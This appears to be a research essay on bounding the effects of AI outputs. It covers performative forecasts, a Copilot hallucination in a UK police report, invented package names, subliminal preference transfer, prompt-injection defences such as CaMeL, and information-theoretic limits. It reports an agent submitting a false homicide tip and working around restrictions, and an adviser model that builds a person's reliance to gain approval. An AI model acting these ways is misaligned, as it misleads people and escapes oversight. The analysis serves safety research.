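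An invented example of a bank run shows how there can be several self-confirming forecasts. Depositors ignore any forecast of failure up to 20%, so the true chance of failure stays at 5%. As the forecast rises from 20% to 60%, panic spreads and the true chance rises in a straight line to 95%, where it remains for higher forecasts. Forecasts of 5%, 32% and 95% are self-confirming because each equals the chance of failure it produces. The 32% forecast is unstable. If an analyst publishes 33%, the chance becomes about 34%, and repeatedly updating the forecast to match the new chance carries it up to 95%. Starting at 31%, the same updates carry it down to 5%.

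Suppose a bank's chance of failure becomes 5% if an analyst publishes a forecast of 5%, and 95% if the analyst publishes 95%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have the same expected squared error, 0.0475, so a record of accuracy cannot show which was better for depositors. If the analyst can publish only these two numbers, one bit of output changes the bank's chance of failure by 90 percentage points.

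A short list of allowed outputs can also rule out every correct answer. If a bar fills up when the forecast is "quiet" and stays empty when the forecast is "busy", a forecaster limited to those two words can't be right. A forecaster who could publish any percentage would have at least one forecast that proved accurate once published, provided that small changes in the forecast changed customers' behavior only slightly.

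Perdomo and colleagues apply the same idea to predictive models with many adjustable parameters. Write θ for the parameters, D(θ) for the data that result when people react to a model with those parameters, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's error on a piece of data z. A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest average error on the data that its own use produces:

θ_PS = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_PS)

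*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the process as a loop in which developers fit a model, people's responses to it change the data, and the developers fit it again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this retraining settles at a stable point if people's reactions are weak enough, specifically if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most the data can move when the parameters change by one unit, γ measures the curvature of the error, and β measures how quickly the error's slope changes with the data. For the squared error of a single probability, γ and β are equal, so ε has to be below 1. In the bank run, the slope of people's response reaches 2.25, so the condition fails.

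Stability does not mean that the forecast is the one with the smallest error. Suppose a website publishes the chance p that a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target, and backers react so that the true chance is 0.5 + 0.8(p − 0.5). The slope is 0.8, so retraining leads to the only self-confirming forecast, 50%. But the website would have a smaller average error if it published something more extreme:

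| Published chance | True chance after people react | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.154 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.100 |

Publishing 0% gives the same error as publishing 100%, and the stable forecast gives the largest error of all. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a more general example in which retraining leads to the point with the largest error. A website designed only to reduce its error would push every campaign towards either certain success or certain failure. Armstrong and O'Rorke's proposal to reward an oracle only for answers that nobody reads is meant to remove this kind of incentive.

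Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a system can predict well. It can learn how people behave, or it can steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. They count any push on the population as steering, however imprecise. They also discuss *performative power*, a measure of how far a platform can move people through its predictions. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes, and raises the question of whether such predictions are valuable.

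These mathematical results don't show how strongly people react to any particular forecast. The shape of g depends on who publishes the forecast and who hears it. It is probably almost flat for an unknown blogger's prediction about a bank, but it may be steep for a central bank's prediction. The designer of a forecasting system would need to know g to bound the effects of a forecast.

### A false answer in a police report

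A police case from Birmingham, England, shows how text from an AI system can enter an official decision. Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, were due to play Aston Villa there on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police briefed Birmingham City Council's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of local bodies that advises on public events, about the risks. The fullest accounts are in the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) and a letter to the Home Secretary from Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales.

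The police had real reasons for concern. In September they had received intelligence that some people in Birmingham intended to arm themselves before the match. Serious disorder had also broken out in Amsterdam when Maccabi played Ajax in November 2024. On 1 October, West Midlands officers discussed that match with Dutch police by video. Nobody recorded the meeting, and the West Midlands officer who took handwritten notes threw them away after writing them up in an email.

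The police told the group on 7 October that Maccabi fans might cause disorder, and the next day recommended that it review whether away fans should attend. The group's chair asked for a clearer reason, and on 10 October the commander in charge replied with a letter about Amsterdam. According to the Home Affairs Committee, some of the questionable information in the letter came from an AI search. On 16 October the group decided to exclude Maccabi's fans. Cooke found that the police's spoken briefing that day did not repeat the letter's errors, but that the commanders who recommended the ban would have had them in mind.

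The decision drew heavy public criticism, and the group met again on 24 October. The chair wanted a written report that would support "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The police supplied one, which stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United in the Europa Conference League on 9 November 2023, but no such match had taken place. Cooke (2026) reports in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that a police interviewee said the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it a hallucination, the usual word for something an AI system has made up.

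Several people could have stopped the false match before it reached the group by searching a fixture list. The Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates complaints against the police in England and Wales, says a staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Some of the report's contents did not go through the force's intelligence department, and the officer responsible for intelligence did not help prepare it. Senior officers then repeated Copilot's inaccurate information about Amsterdam to both the advisory group and Parliament. The Home Affairs Committee thought the group did not challenge the police enough.

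A search result gained authority when the police put it in their report, because the group was used to accepting the force's advice. The request for better evidence should have been a check, but it gave the police a reason to add more claims. By then they had already recommended the ban, and Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced what they told the group.

The false match also had effects after the game. Chief Constable Craig Guildford told MPs on 1 December that it came from "social media scraping", and on 6 January that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. On 12 January he wrote to the Home Affairs Committee to say that the source was Copilot. The committee found that he had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence, but it criticised his lack of curiosity. On 14 January the Home Secretary, Shabana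 Mahmood, said she no longer had confidence in him (UnHerd, 2026). He later announced his retirement, according to The JC.

The force suspended its officers' use of Copilot, and the suspension was still in place in March, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026). In August, the IOPC told Guildford, the staff member and a senior officer that it was investigating them for possible gross misconduct, and two other officers that it was investigating them for possible misconduct. It has not decided whether any of them has a case to answer. In September, the police inspectorate recommended that chief constables set up robust checks on intelligence prepared with AI, and that members of safety groups declare when they have used AI (Police Professional, *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*,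 2026).

Copilot's contribution to the ban is much less clear. The false match cannot have caused the original decision, because it appeared in a report written about a week later. The IOPC said that report underpinned the ban, but this can apply only to the decision to keep it. The information in the letter of 10 October came before the ban, but the police already favoured excluding the fans and had other reasons, including the risk of protests and their conversation with the Dutch police. Nobody knows whether the group would have decided differently without the AI search. The later effects are easier to trace to Copilot, since without the false match there would have been no denials about where it came from.

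Limiting Copilot to "yes" and "no" might have kept the invented date and opponent out of the report. But if an officer had asked whether Maccabi fans had attacked residents of Amsterdam, Copilot could still have falsely answered "yes", and the officer could have written that claim into the report.

### Small averages and large single decisions

The persuasion and feed experiments mostly found average shifts of between two and twelve points, many of them measured immediately. These are good estimates for the people and systems studied, because random assignment rules out most other explanations. They give some support to the view that a typical output has little effect on a typical reader. But these averages count every participant equally, even though some people's decisions affect many others. If a chatbot moves a police commander's opinion by two points, nothing may change, or the commander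 may pass the threshold for recommending a ban on every visiting fan, and the ban may follow.

The Birmingham case has the opposite weakness. It shows in detail how an institution can take up a false output, but it is public because it became a scandal. Nobody has counted the searches that police officers checked and threw away during the same months, so the case can't show how often institutions take up false outputs. It is also weak evidence of how much an AI system influenced the decision, since the ban had many other causes. The NEH case has the same limitation.

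More capable systems could change these findings in either direction. A better search tool would probably not have invented the football match that embarrassed the police, but officers might check its answers less often, and a rare mistake would then spread further. A more persuasive system might move opinion by more than twelve points, or readers might learn to distrust it, as they did when they thought ChatGPT was politically biased. The experiments assigned the models a position to argue for and a randomly chosen person to talk to, so they did not test a system that could choose its own aim, or work out which reader had the authority to act and what evidence that reader needed before acting.

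## How software turns text and fixed tool calls into further actions

A police officer or a voter usually has to believe a text before acting on it, but a program only needs text in the right format. The sentence "delete all orders from before June" is harmless in a printed report, but it deletes the orders if a program translates it into a database's query language and sends it to the database. A chat program that previews links contacts the linked address as soon as a message appears, so a one-click "cancel my booking" link may cancel the booking before anyone clicks it. An installer downloads the programs named in a list of required software. When a developer trains a second AI model on a first model's answers, those answers change the second model's behaviour.

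### One call with many possible effects

A tool call looks more predictable than free text, because developers have written down the tool's name and the arguments it accepts. But they have specified only the request. Write c for the call, W for the state of the system that answers it, and E for the effect:

E = h(c, W)

A menu limits c. It does not limit W, and whoever maintains the answering system can change h.

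Suppose a company gives an assistant a tool that sends a prepared notice to the mailing list "updates". During testing, the list contains 40 employees. A year later, the marketing department adds two million customers to it. The same call now reaches about 50,000 times as many people, although nobody has changed the model, the tool or the menu.

The command for installing a software package works similarly. Programmers build on packages that other people have written and published in public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. The command `pip install <name>` fetches whatever package PyPI currently lists under that name. PyPI had about 857,000 names in 2026, according to Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), so choosing one takes just under 20 bits, fewer than putting ten posts in order. The package can be almost any length, and installing it can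 run whatever code its author has included.

### Packages that do not exist

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often AI models recommend software packages that don't exist. They gave 16 models thousands of programming tasks, some from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and others that a model had written from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Only about 7% of the output included install commands, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code needed. They compared the resulting 2.23 million package names with the package registries' lists from January 2024.

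Of those names, 19.7% matched no package, and they included 205,474 different made-up names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

A command that uses an invented package name normally produces an error message, and the programmer looks for the right package. But anyone can register an unused name, and if someone registers it with malicious code, the same command runs that code. Only W has changed, not the model's output. The code can then spread to other software that depends on the infected program.

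The danger is greater if a model invents the same name repeatedly, because more people will then try to install it. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The name reappeared all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. To test whether people would install such a package, security researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless one under a name that models kept inventing. It was downloaded 30,000 times in three months, according to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. Download counts can include automated copying, so fewer than 30,000 people may have installed it.

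Churilov repeated the main measurement with five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. All five models produced the same 104 nonexistent names, so a single malicious package published under one of those names could reach users of several companies' models. Churilov did not test coding agents that can search for information, which might make far fewer mistakes of this kind.

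Of the 2,282 package names that did not exist when the models suggested them, people registered 25 within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect 22 of the others, and some people register such names to protect users. In a separate check, he found that the models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

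Judging by these figures, the typical invented name probably does no harm. Suppose models make a million package suggestions, 4% of them invented, and suggest each invented name equally often. If one invented name in 2,282 acquires malware, about 18 of the million suggestions will be dangerous. The number would be much higher if models suggested the name with malware more often than the others. Anyone who follows a dangerous suggestion runs a stranger's program on their own computer.

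Limiting the model to names that exist in a public registry would not solve the problem, because strangers can add a name by registering a malicious package under it. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) found that half of the suspicious names their detector flagged already belonged to registered packages, which were low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

### Numbers that pass on a preference

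Training data can have effects that are harder to foresee, because the text need not look like an instruction or a name. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. A language model with some preference writes only sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers picks up the preference.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) largely followed the original design. The researchers instructed a teacher to love a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter discarded every answer that was badly formatted or contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators. The researchers trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers without showing it the instruction about the animal. They then gave it 50 prompts, such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100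 times each.

The filter enforced the menu perfectly, and no word reached the student. Whether a preference did depended on how the researchers trained it. They mostly used LoRA, a common method that keeps a model's original parameters and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix of original parameters W₀, the adjusted matrix is

W₀ + (α/r)BA

where α sets the strength of the addition. The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and it determines how much the student can change. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, LoRA with a rank of 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

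The student in the results below was based on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and its teacher had a preference for wolves. Before training, 8.9% of the student's answers mentioned a wolf. The student's system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes a conversation, identified it only as Qwen, a helpful assistant.

| LoRA rank | Answers mentioning a wolf, same system prompt as in training | Answers mentioning a wolf, no system prompt |
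|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

Training on numbers made the student more than five times as likely to mention a wolf at a rank of 32, but less likely at a rank of 2. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all of the model's parameters, and it nearly disappeared without the system prompt. They found no transfer for dolphins, and none in Meta's Llama 3.1. They conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unreliable way to pass on behaviour.

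Other researchers have also found this effect. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* confirmed the original finding for animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, though the size of the effect differed somewhat. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students were trained on numbers from teachers that loved or hated either owls or the colour crimson. Students named owls as their favourite 9% of the time if their teacher loved them and 0% if it hated them. For crimson, the figures were 65% and 3%. Whether their teacher loved or hated the owl or the colour, students also came to represent unrelated images as closer to it, so training on the numbers passed on an association as well as a preference.

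The effect also extends to skills and to text other than numbers. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model trained to count letters answered unrelated instructions, and a student model was trained on those answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher.

### Whether the two models must share a starting point

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different random parameters. They also offered a theoretical account of why a shared starting point might matter, and a simplified version of it needs only a little algebra. Let θ₀ be the parameters that both models start with, and let θ₀ + δ be the teacher's parameters after training has given it a preference. If δ is small, it changes the teacher's output on a given prompt by about Jδ, where J records how sensitive the output is to each parameter.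 Training the student to copy that output moves its parameters by

ηJᵀJδ

where η is a small step size. The dot product of this step with δ is η|Jδ|², which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction whenever δ makes any difference to the output, even if the output is only a list of numbers. If the student had started from other parameters, it would have had a different J, and the step could have pointed either way.

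The argument shows that the student moves towards the teacher overall, but not that it picks up the preference for wolves in particular. It also assumes that training changed the teacher's parameters. Nief and colleagues gave their teacher its preference through a system prompt, so the argument applies only loosely to their experiments.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) later found transfer between models that differed in initial parameters, training data, size and architecture. The researchers also replaced a teacher's sequences with artificial ones that preserved only how often each number appeared. In some models, these frequencies alone were enough to transfer much of the preference. A shared starting point may make transfer easier, but a designer can't rule out transfer because two models come from different companies.

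A teacher model has little ability to steer its students this way, because the same numbers can produce a strong preference, a weak one or none, depending on choices the student's developers make. But training does widen the effects that a channel limited to numbers can have. A model trained on the numbers may answer differently on subjects unrelated to them, such as its favourite animal, whereas printing them in a table would have no such effect.

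### A form on a police website

An ordinary action by an AI agent can also have an unexpected effect because of who receives it. Anthropic's October 2026 report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes one such case. On 18 July, the company had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude filled in a form to say that it might have information about an unsolved murder listed on the site.

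The interface let the model submit forms, and the model used it to submit a false tip in a homicide case. An invented entry would have mattered little on many other websites. The tip site's records show that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, 81 days later.

Part of the delay may be due to where Anthropic looked first. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company found most of its cases in a review that began in July with cybersecurity tests and only later covered other runs. It also describes cases in which Claude worked around technical restrictions. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, but switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring reliably catches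 such behaviour.

The tip had little impact, but Anthropic could not take credit for that, because the police department's spam filter stopped it and nothing suggests that the people who set up the test knew about the filter or relied on it. A more convincing tip might have got through and taken up a detective's time. The filtering also had a drawback, since nobody at the department saw the tip and so nobody there could complain to Anthropic about it.

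In this case, the model had the internet access that Anthropic intended. In a separate assessment in September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which it had told Claude that a test environment had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected. If a designer works out a limit on effects for the intended channel, that limit may not apply to the channel the model actually has.

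### Designs that control what data can influence

Engineers can address some of these problems by building the software around a model so that certain influences are impossible. Most of this work is about prompt injection, in which somebody plants text in a document or website so that a model will follow it as an instruction. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the rule that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

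The simplest design lets the model choose only among predefined actions. A customer-service assistant might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the password settings. The results of an action never go back to the model, so text hidden in them can't affect what it does next.

A more flexible design makes the model commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The assistant plans two steps, which are to read the calendar and to send an email to the boss's address. Write r for the user's request, u for the text in the calendar, T for the list of tools the assistant calls, and x for the body of the email:

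T = f(r)
x = g(r, u)

The calendar text u does not appear in the equation for T, so the assistant will call the same two tools in the same order whatever somebody writes in a calendar entry. But the equation for x includes u, so a malicious entry can still change what the boss reads.

A third design gives each document to a separate model that has no tools. For example, when the system collects a month's invoices, each model reads one file and returns only yes or no, depending on whether the file contains an invoice. A malicious file can cause the system to include it wrongly, but it can't affect how the system treats any other file.

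CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, restricts tool calls by tracking where data came from. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model writes a plan from the user's request, and a second model, without tools, processes untrusted material. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It records the source of each piece of data and checks that record against a security policy before every tool call. If the policy allows invoices to go only to addresses the user typed, text inside an invoice can't change the recipient.

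A fixed plan prevents untrusted text from influencing the choice of tools, and a data-flow policy can prevent it from influencing a particular argument, while shortening a menu does neither. The guarantee holds even when the planted text completely fools the model that reads it, because that model doesn't decide which calls go ahead.

The guarantee depends on a correct policy and interpreter. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a similar system with a formally verified interpreter, reports holes in CaMeL's defences. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that features of the restricted Python used for CaMeL's plans prevent strong guarantees about how information flows. Engineers can fix such faults, but a harder problem is that the protection stops systems from doing useful work.

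### The cost in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks for AI agents, while completing about as many tasks as before. Other systems have had larger drops in task completion. *SPA* (2026) tested a design that plans before it reads any data. Without data-flow checks, it completed 53.0% of AgentDojo's tasks, and four attacks succeeded. With the checks, none of 949 attacks succeeded, but task completion fell to 29.0%.

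The checks stopped about 53% of the trials before the plan could run, typically because the plan used untrusted output from one tool as an argument to a more sensitive one. Useful tasks often require this. To pay a bill, for example, an assistant has to take the amount from the bill, which somebody else wrote. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) found the same problem with a system called FIDES, which blocked most of the banking tasks because they involved reading an untrusted file.

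Better models recover some of the loss. FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with OpenAI's o1 model and 41% with the older GPT-4o, which made more planning mistakes. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that the loss grows with the number of tool calls a task needs. If, hypothetically, the checks wrongly blocked 5% of calls, independently of one another, a task with ten calls would have a 60% chance of getting through, and a task with twenty would have a 36% chance. The same study found that giving the sensitive calls to a few specific agents can reduce the loss.

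Developers can also make exceptions. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that some kinds of task need weaker defences, and its system requires developers to state each exception openly. Each exception makes the system more useful by restoring a link that the design had removed, so the developer has to decide whether the task is worth the risk.

### Where the guarantee ends

A data-flow guarantee is possible because the inside of the interpreter is almost a closed system. Every piece of data there passes through code the engineers wrote, so they can list every path and block the ones they don't want. This is no longer true when the interpreter calls a tool.

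In the example of the email to the boss, the assistant's interpreter records that part of the text came from a calendar entry that a stranger may have written, but an ordinary email doesn't carry that record. The boss sees a message from an employee, and so does any AI assistant that the boss uses to sort the mail. If that assistant trusts messages from colleagues, it will also trust the stranger's text, which the first system would not have done. A company could make its own programs pass the record along, but it can't do the same for outside firms, or for a person who reads a figure in an email and types it into a form.

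Tracking untrusted data also doesn't prevent mistakes that come from the model itself. If a planning model invents a package name, the check on the name's origin accepts it because the system trusts everything in the plan. The installer then fetches whatever a stranger has registered under that name. Similarly, as far as the public accounts show, nobody had tricked Claude into sending the false police tip. Removing the ability to submit forms would have prevented the tip, but it would also have prevented every legitimate task that involves a form.

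Predefined actions still make a designer's problem much smaller, because the designer can study a short list of tools one at a time instead of considering everything a model could write. That may be enough for a tool that only shows customers the status of their own orders. For tools that send messages, pay people or install software, the designer also needs to know about the systems that respond. Some of those systems can be made more predictable. For example, an installer can reject any file that doesn't match a fingerprint recorded in advance, so the same call installs the same code next year as it does today. The code's effects will still depend on the machine that runs it and on who relies on that machine.

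## What a limit on bits guarantees

A broker's cap or a data-flow policy protects only the paths that somebody thought to guard. A limit on bits restricts the system's choice of output before any path begins, and elementary probability then gives a guarantee that covers even paths missing from the designer's model. To use this guarantee, the designer has to estimate the risk from choosing an output at random, which may be hard.

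### The k-fold bound

Suppose an electricity company asks an AI system to choose from a menu of k = 1,024 maintenance schedules for its power lines. The choice carries at most ten bits. Let C be a region-wide blackout, and let P(C | do(a)) be the chance of one if the company adopts schedule a. Let r be the average of these chances over the menu, which is also the chance of a blackout if the company adopts a schedule picked uniformly at random.

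The system may do much worse than a random pick, because it may have studied weather forecasts and the state of every line. Write o for everything it has observed, and P(a | o) for the chance that it then picks schedule a. The chance of a blackout is

P(C) = Σ_o P(o) Σ_a P(a | o) P(C | o, do(a))

No probability is greater than 1, so replacing P(a | o) with 1 can only raise the total:

P(C) ≤ Σ_a Σ_o P(o) P(C | o, do(a)) = Σ_a P(C | do(a)) = k × r

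Choosing a schedule can cause a blackout only if at least one schedule on the menu would cause one. Even if the system picked a harmful schedule whenever the menu contained one, the probability of a blackout would be at most the sum of the k schedules' separate risks.

This derivation doesn't depend on the system's goals or intelligence, or on a causal graph. The true value of P(C | do(a)) includes the effects of any path the designer has overlooked, such as the newsletters in the share-scoring example.

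*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses the same inequality to study when an analyst can safely reuse data. An analyst who looks at a dataset and then chooses a hypothesis to test on it may find a pattern that exists only in that dataset. If each hypothesis, fixed in advance, would mislead the analyst with probability at most β, and the first look can produce only k different results, then the chance of being misled is at most kβ. The dataset corresponds to the world that the AI has observed, and the result of the first look corresponds to the AI's output.

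If a random pick has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing the bad event, the bound gives these limits:

| Menu | Bits | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 answers | 1 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,024 answers | 10 | about 1 in a million |
| 1,048,576 answers | 20 | about 1 in 950 |
| 1.07 billion answers | 30 | no guarantee |
| Two tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 33 | no guarantee |

Each extra bit doubles the limit on an event's probability. For a one-in-a-billion event, the limit passes 1 after about 30 bits and no longer rules anything out. A language model that can write any two tokens (words or pieces of words) already has ten billion possible outputs, or about 33 bits. Counting bits therefore gives no useful protection against such an event in ordinary chatbot replies.

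The inequality also applies to good events, so a system that chooses from a short list is useful only if someone has already put good answers on the list. If a randomly chosen item has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a cure for some disease, even a perfect system choosing among 1,024 items can raise that chance only to about one in a million.

### Repeated answers

A system that gives T answers, each from a menu of k items, can produce k^T different sequences, so the bound on its risk is k^T times the risk of a random sequence. Three ten-bit answers allow about 1.07 billion sequences. If a random sequence has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a blackout, the bound exceeds 1 after the third answer and no longer guarantees anything.

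The designer also has to know the risk of whole sequences, which tests of single answers may not reveal. Suppose three lines carry power into the region and any one of them can carry the full load. A schedule that takes one line out of service is harmless, so someone who tested each schedule separately would measure zero risk. But three schedules in a row that each take out a different line would black out the region if nobody had put the earlier lines back in service.

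The risk grows much more slowly if the harm from each answer doesn't depend on the others. A blackout then requires at least one answer that would be harmful by itself, so the risks add up instead of multiplying:

P(C) ≤ T × k × r

For three answers from a menu of 1,024, with r at one in a billion, the limit is about three in a million. Adding the risks of the answers, instead of counting every possible sequence of them, makes an enormous difference for a tool that gives many short answers. If each of the 1,162 grant descriptions at the NEH had received only a yes or no, and a random answer had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing some harm, adding the risks would give a limit of about 2.3 in a million. The number of possible sequences has 350 digits.

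The right calculation depends on the harm. Adding is reasonable for a clerical mistake that affects one scholar's grant, but not for the disappearance of a subject from American universities, which depends on the pattern of answers across hundreds of grants.

### How steering fades with distance

The k-fold bound concerns one event at a time. Information theory also has a measure of how far a system changes the whole range of outcomes. For two probability distributions P and B over the same items, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is

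D(P‖B) = Σ_a P(a) log2(P(a)/B(a))

Here B is the baseline's probability distribution over the options and P is the system's. The divergence is zero if the two are the same. If the baseline picks uniformly at random from 1,024 schedules and the system always picks the same one, the divergence is ten bits. If the system instead picks uniformly at random from 256 of them, the divergence is two bits. With a uniform baseline over k options, the divergence cannot exceed log2(k), but other baselines allow more. If the system always chooses an option that the baseline picks once in a million times, the divergence is about 20 bits, even if there are only two options.

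This quantity cannot grow as influence passes outward. Let A be the output and M whatever it affects next, such as an official's decision. Assume that M responds to each output in the same way whether the system or the baseline produced it, so that P(m | a) = B(m | a). The probability of a pair (a, m) is the probability of a times the probability of m given a. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the divergence for the pair splits into two parts:

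D(P_AM‖B_AM) = D(P_A‖B_A) + D(P_M|A‖B_M|A)

The last term is the average divergence between the two responses to the same output, and by assumption it is zero. The pair can also be split in the opposite order:

D(P_AM‖B_AM) = D(P_M‖B_M) + D(P_A|M‖B_A|M)

Divergence is never negative, so D(P_M‖B_M) is at most D(P_A‖B_A). This is the data-processing inequality. The same argument applies to whatever M affects, then to whatever that affects, and so on.

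The invented grant example from earlier shows how quickly steering can fade as chance enters at each step. The official cancels 90% of grants after a yes and 20% after a no, and scholars finish 80% of funded books and 30% of unfunded ones. A tool that always answers yes differs from a coin toss by one bit in the answer, 0.42 bits in the official's decision and 0.09 bits in whether the book is finished.

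That reduces control over the outcomes but doesn't make them less important. If the book happened to start a war, the divergence at the book would still be 0.09 bits.

KL divergence is also an average, so a limit on it is weaker than a limit on the menu. A system limited to one bit of KL divergence could behave exactly like the baseline about 96% of the time and, the other 4% of the time, produce an event that the baseline causes once in a billion times. With a menu of two equally likely answers, the same event could have a probability of at most two in a billion. Dwork and colleagues give a similar warning about mutual information, the average number of bits that an output reveals about the data. With one bit of mutual information, a one-in-a-billion event can happen as often as 1.7% of the time. A low average amount of information through a channel therefore doesn't rule out a rare answer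 that carries a lot of information.

### When people trust the AI more than a coin

Both results assume that the rest of the world responds to an output the same way no matter who or what chose it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), a paper about systems that learn to act by copying a person, makes a similar assumption, called fairness, that an action has the same effect whether the copy or the person chose it. Without fairness, even a perfect copy could lead to different events than the person would.

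People often break this assumption. Suppose that when the official knows an answer comes from a coin, he ignores it and cancels 20% of grants. When he believes it comes from an AI, he cancels 90% after a yes and 20% after a no. Now suppose the AI answers at random, exactly as the coin does. The divergence between the two sets of answers is zero, but the official cancels 55% of grants with the AI and 20% with the coin, a divergence of about 0.43 bits. The cancellations therefore diverge more than the answers do, which the theorem rules out when the official responds to both sources in the same way.

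The k-fold bound can fail for the same reason. Suppose engineers check any maintenance schedule chosen at random, which keeps the average risk of a blackout at one in a billion. If they skip the check when the AI recommends a schedule, the average risk might be one in 100,000. The true limit for a menu of 1,024 schedules is then about 1%, ten thousand times what the designer calculated.

A designer can avoid this mistake by measuring the baseline through the same interface. The software would sometimes pass on a random item instead of the AI's choice. The engineers would have agreed to the trial in advance but would not know which answers were random, so they would treat both kinds alike, at least at first.

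Trust also changes with use. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who follows an adviser's messages a fraction ε of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. After each message, the fraction becomes

ε_next = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how much the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The adviser earns approval for each message, and people who already rely on it give more approval. At each round it can send the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less helpful one that does.

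In Oberman's numerical example, a message that builds reliance reduces the adviser's approval by 0.1 units and raises the person's initial reliance from zero to 0.01. That reliance brings the adviser 0.01 units in every later round, and the adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. In a 15-round conversation, a message in the first round brings back only 0.097 units, so the adviser's best strategy is never to build reliance. With 16 rounds, it brings back 0.102 units, and building reliance is worthwhile. If the relationship has no end and reliance doesn't fade, the best strategy is to send 64 such messages, by which time the person follows the adviser's advice about 47% of the time.

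A single check before the first message would find no problem in any of these cases. Oberman shows that an outside limit on how much a person relies on the adviser also limits how far they can lose the ability to secure things for themselves. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. Neither measure reverses what people have already done on its advice. Oberman's model is deliberately simple and leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan of their own.

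The bound for whole sequences still holds if people grow more trusting, as long as they respond only to the answers they have seen. A sequence that makes people more trusting is one of the k^T sequences, and its risk includes whatever they do as a result. But a designer who measures only the risk of a first answer to a cautious user hasn't measured the risk of a whole sequence.

### What observation adds

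How much a system can achieve with a given output depends heavily on what it has observed. The bound allows for a system that has complete information, but most systems have much less, so planning for that case may seem wasteful.

The best-known theorem on this question comes from physics. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, asked how far a controller can reduce the entropy of a system by acting on it. For a state X and an action A, they proved that

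ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; A)

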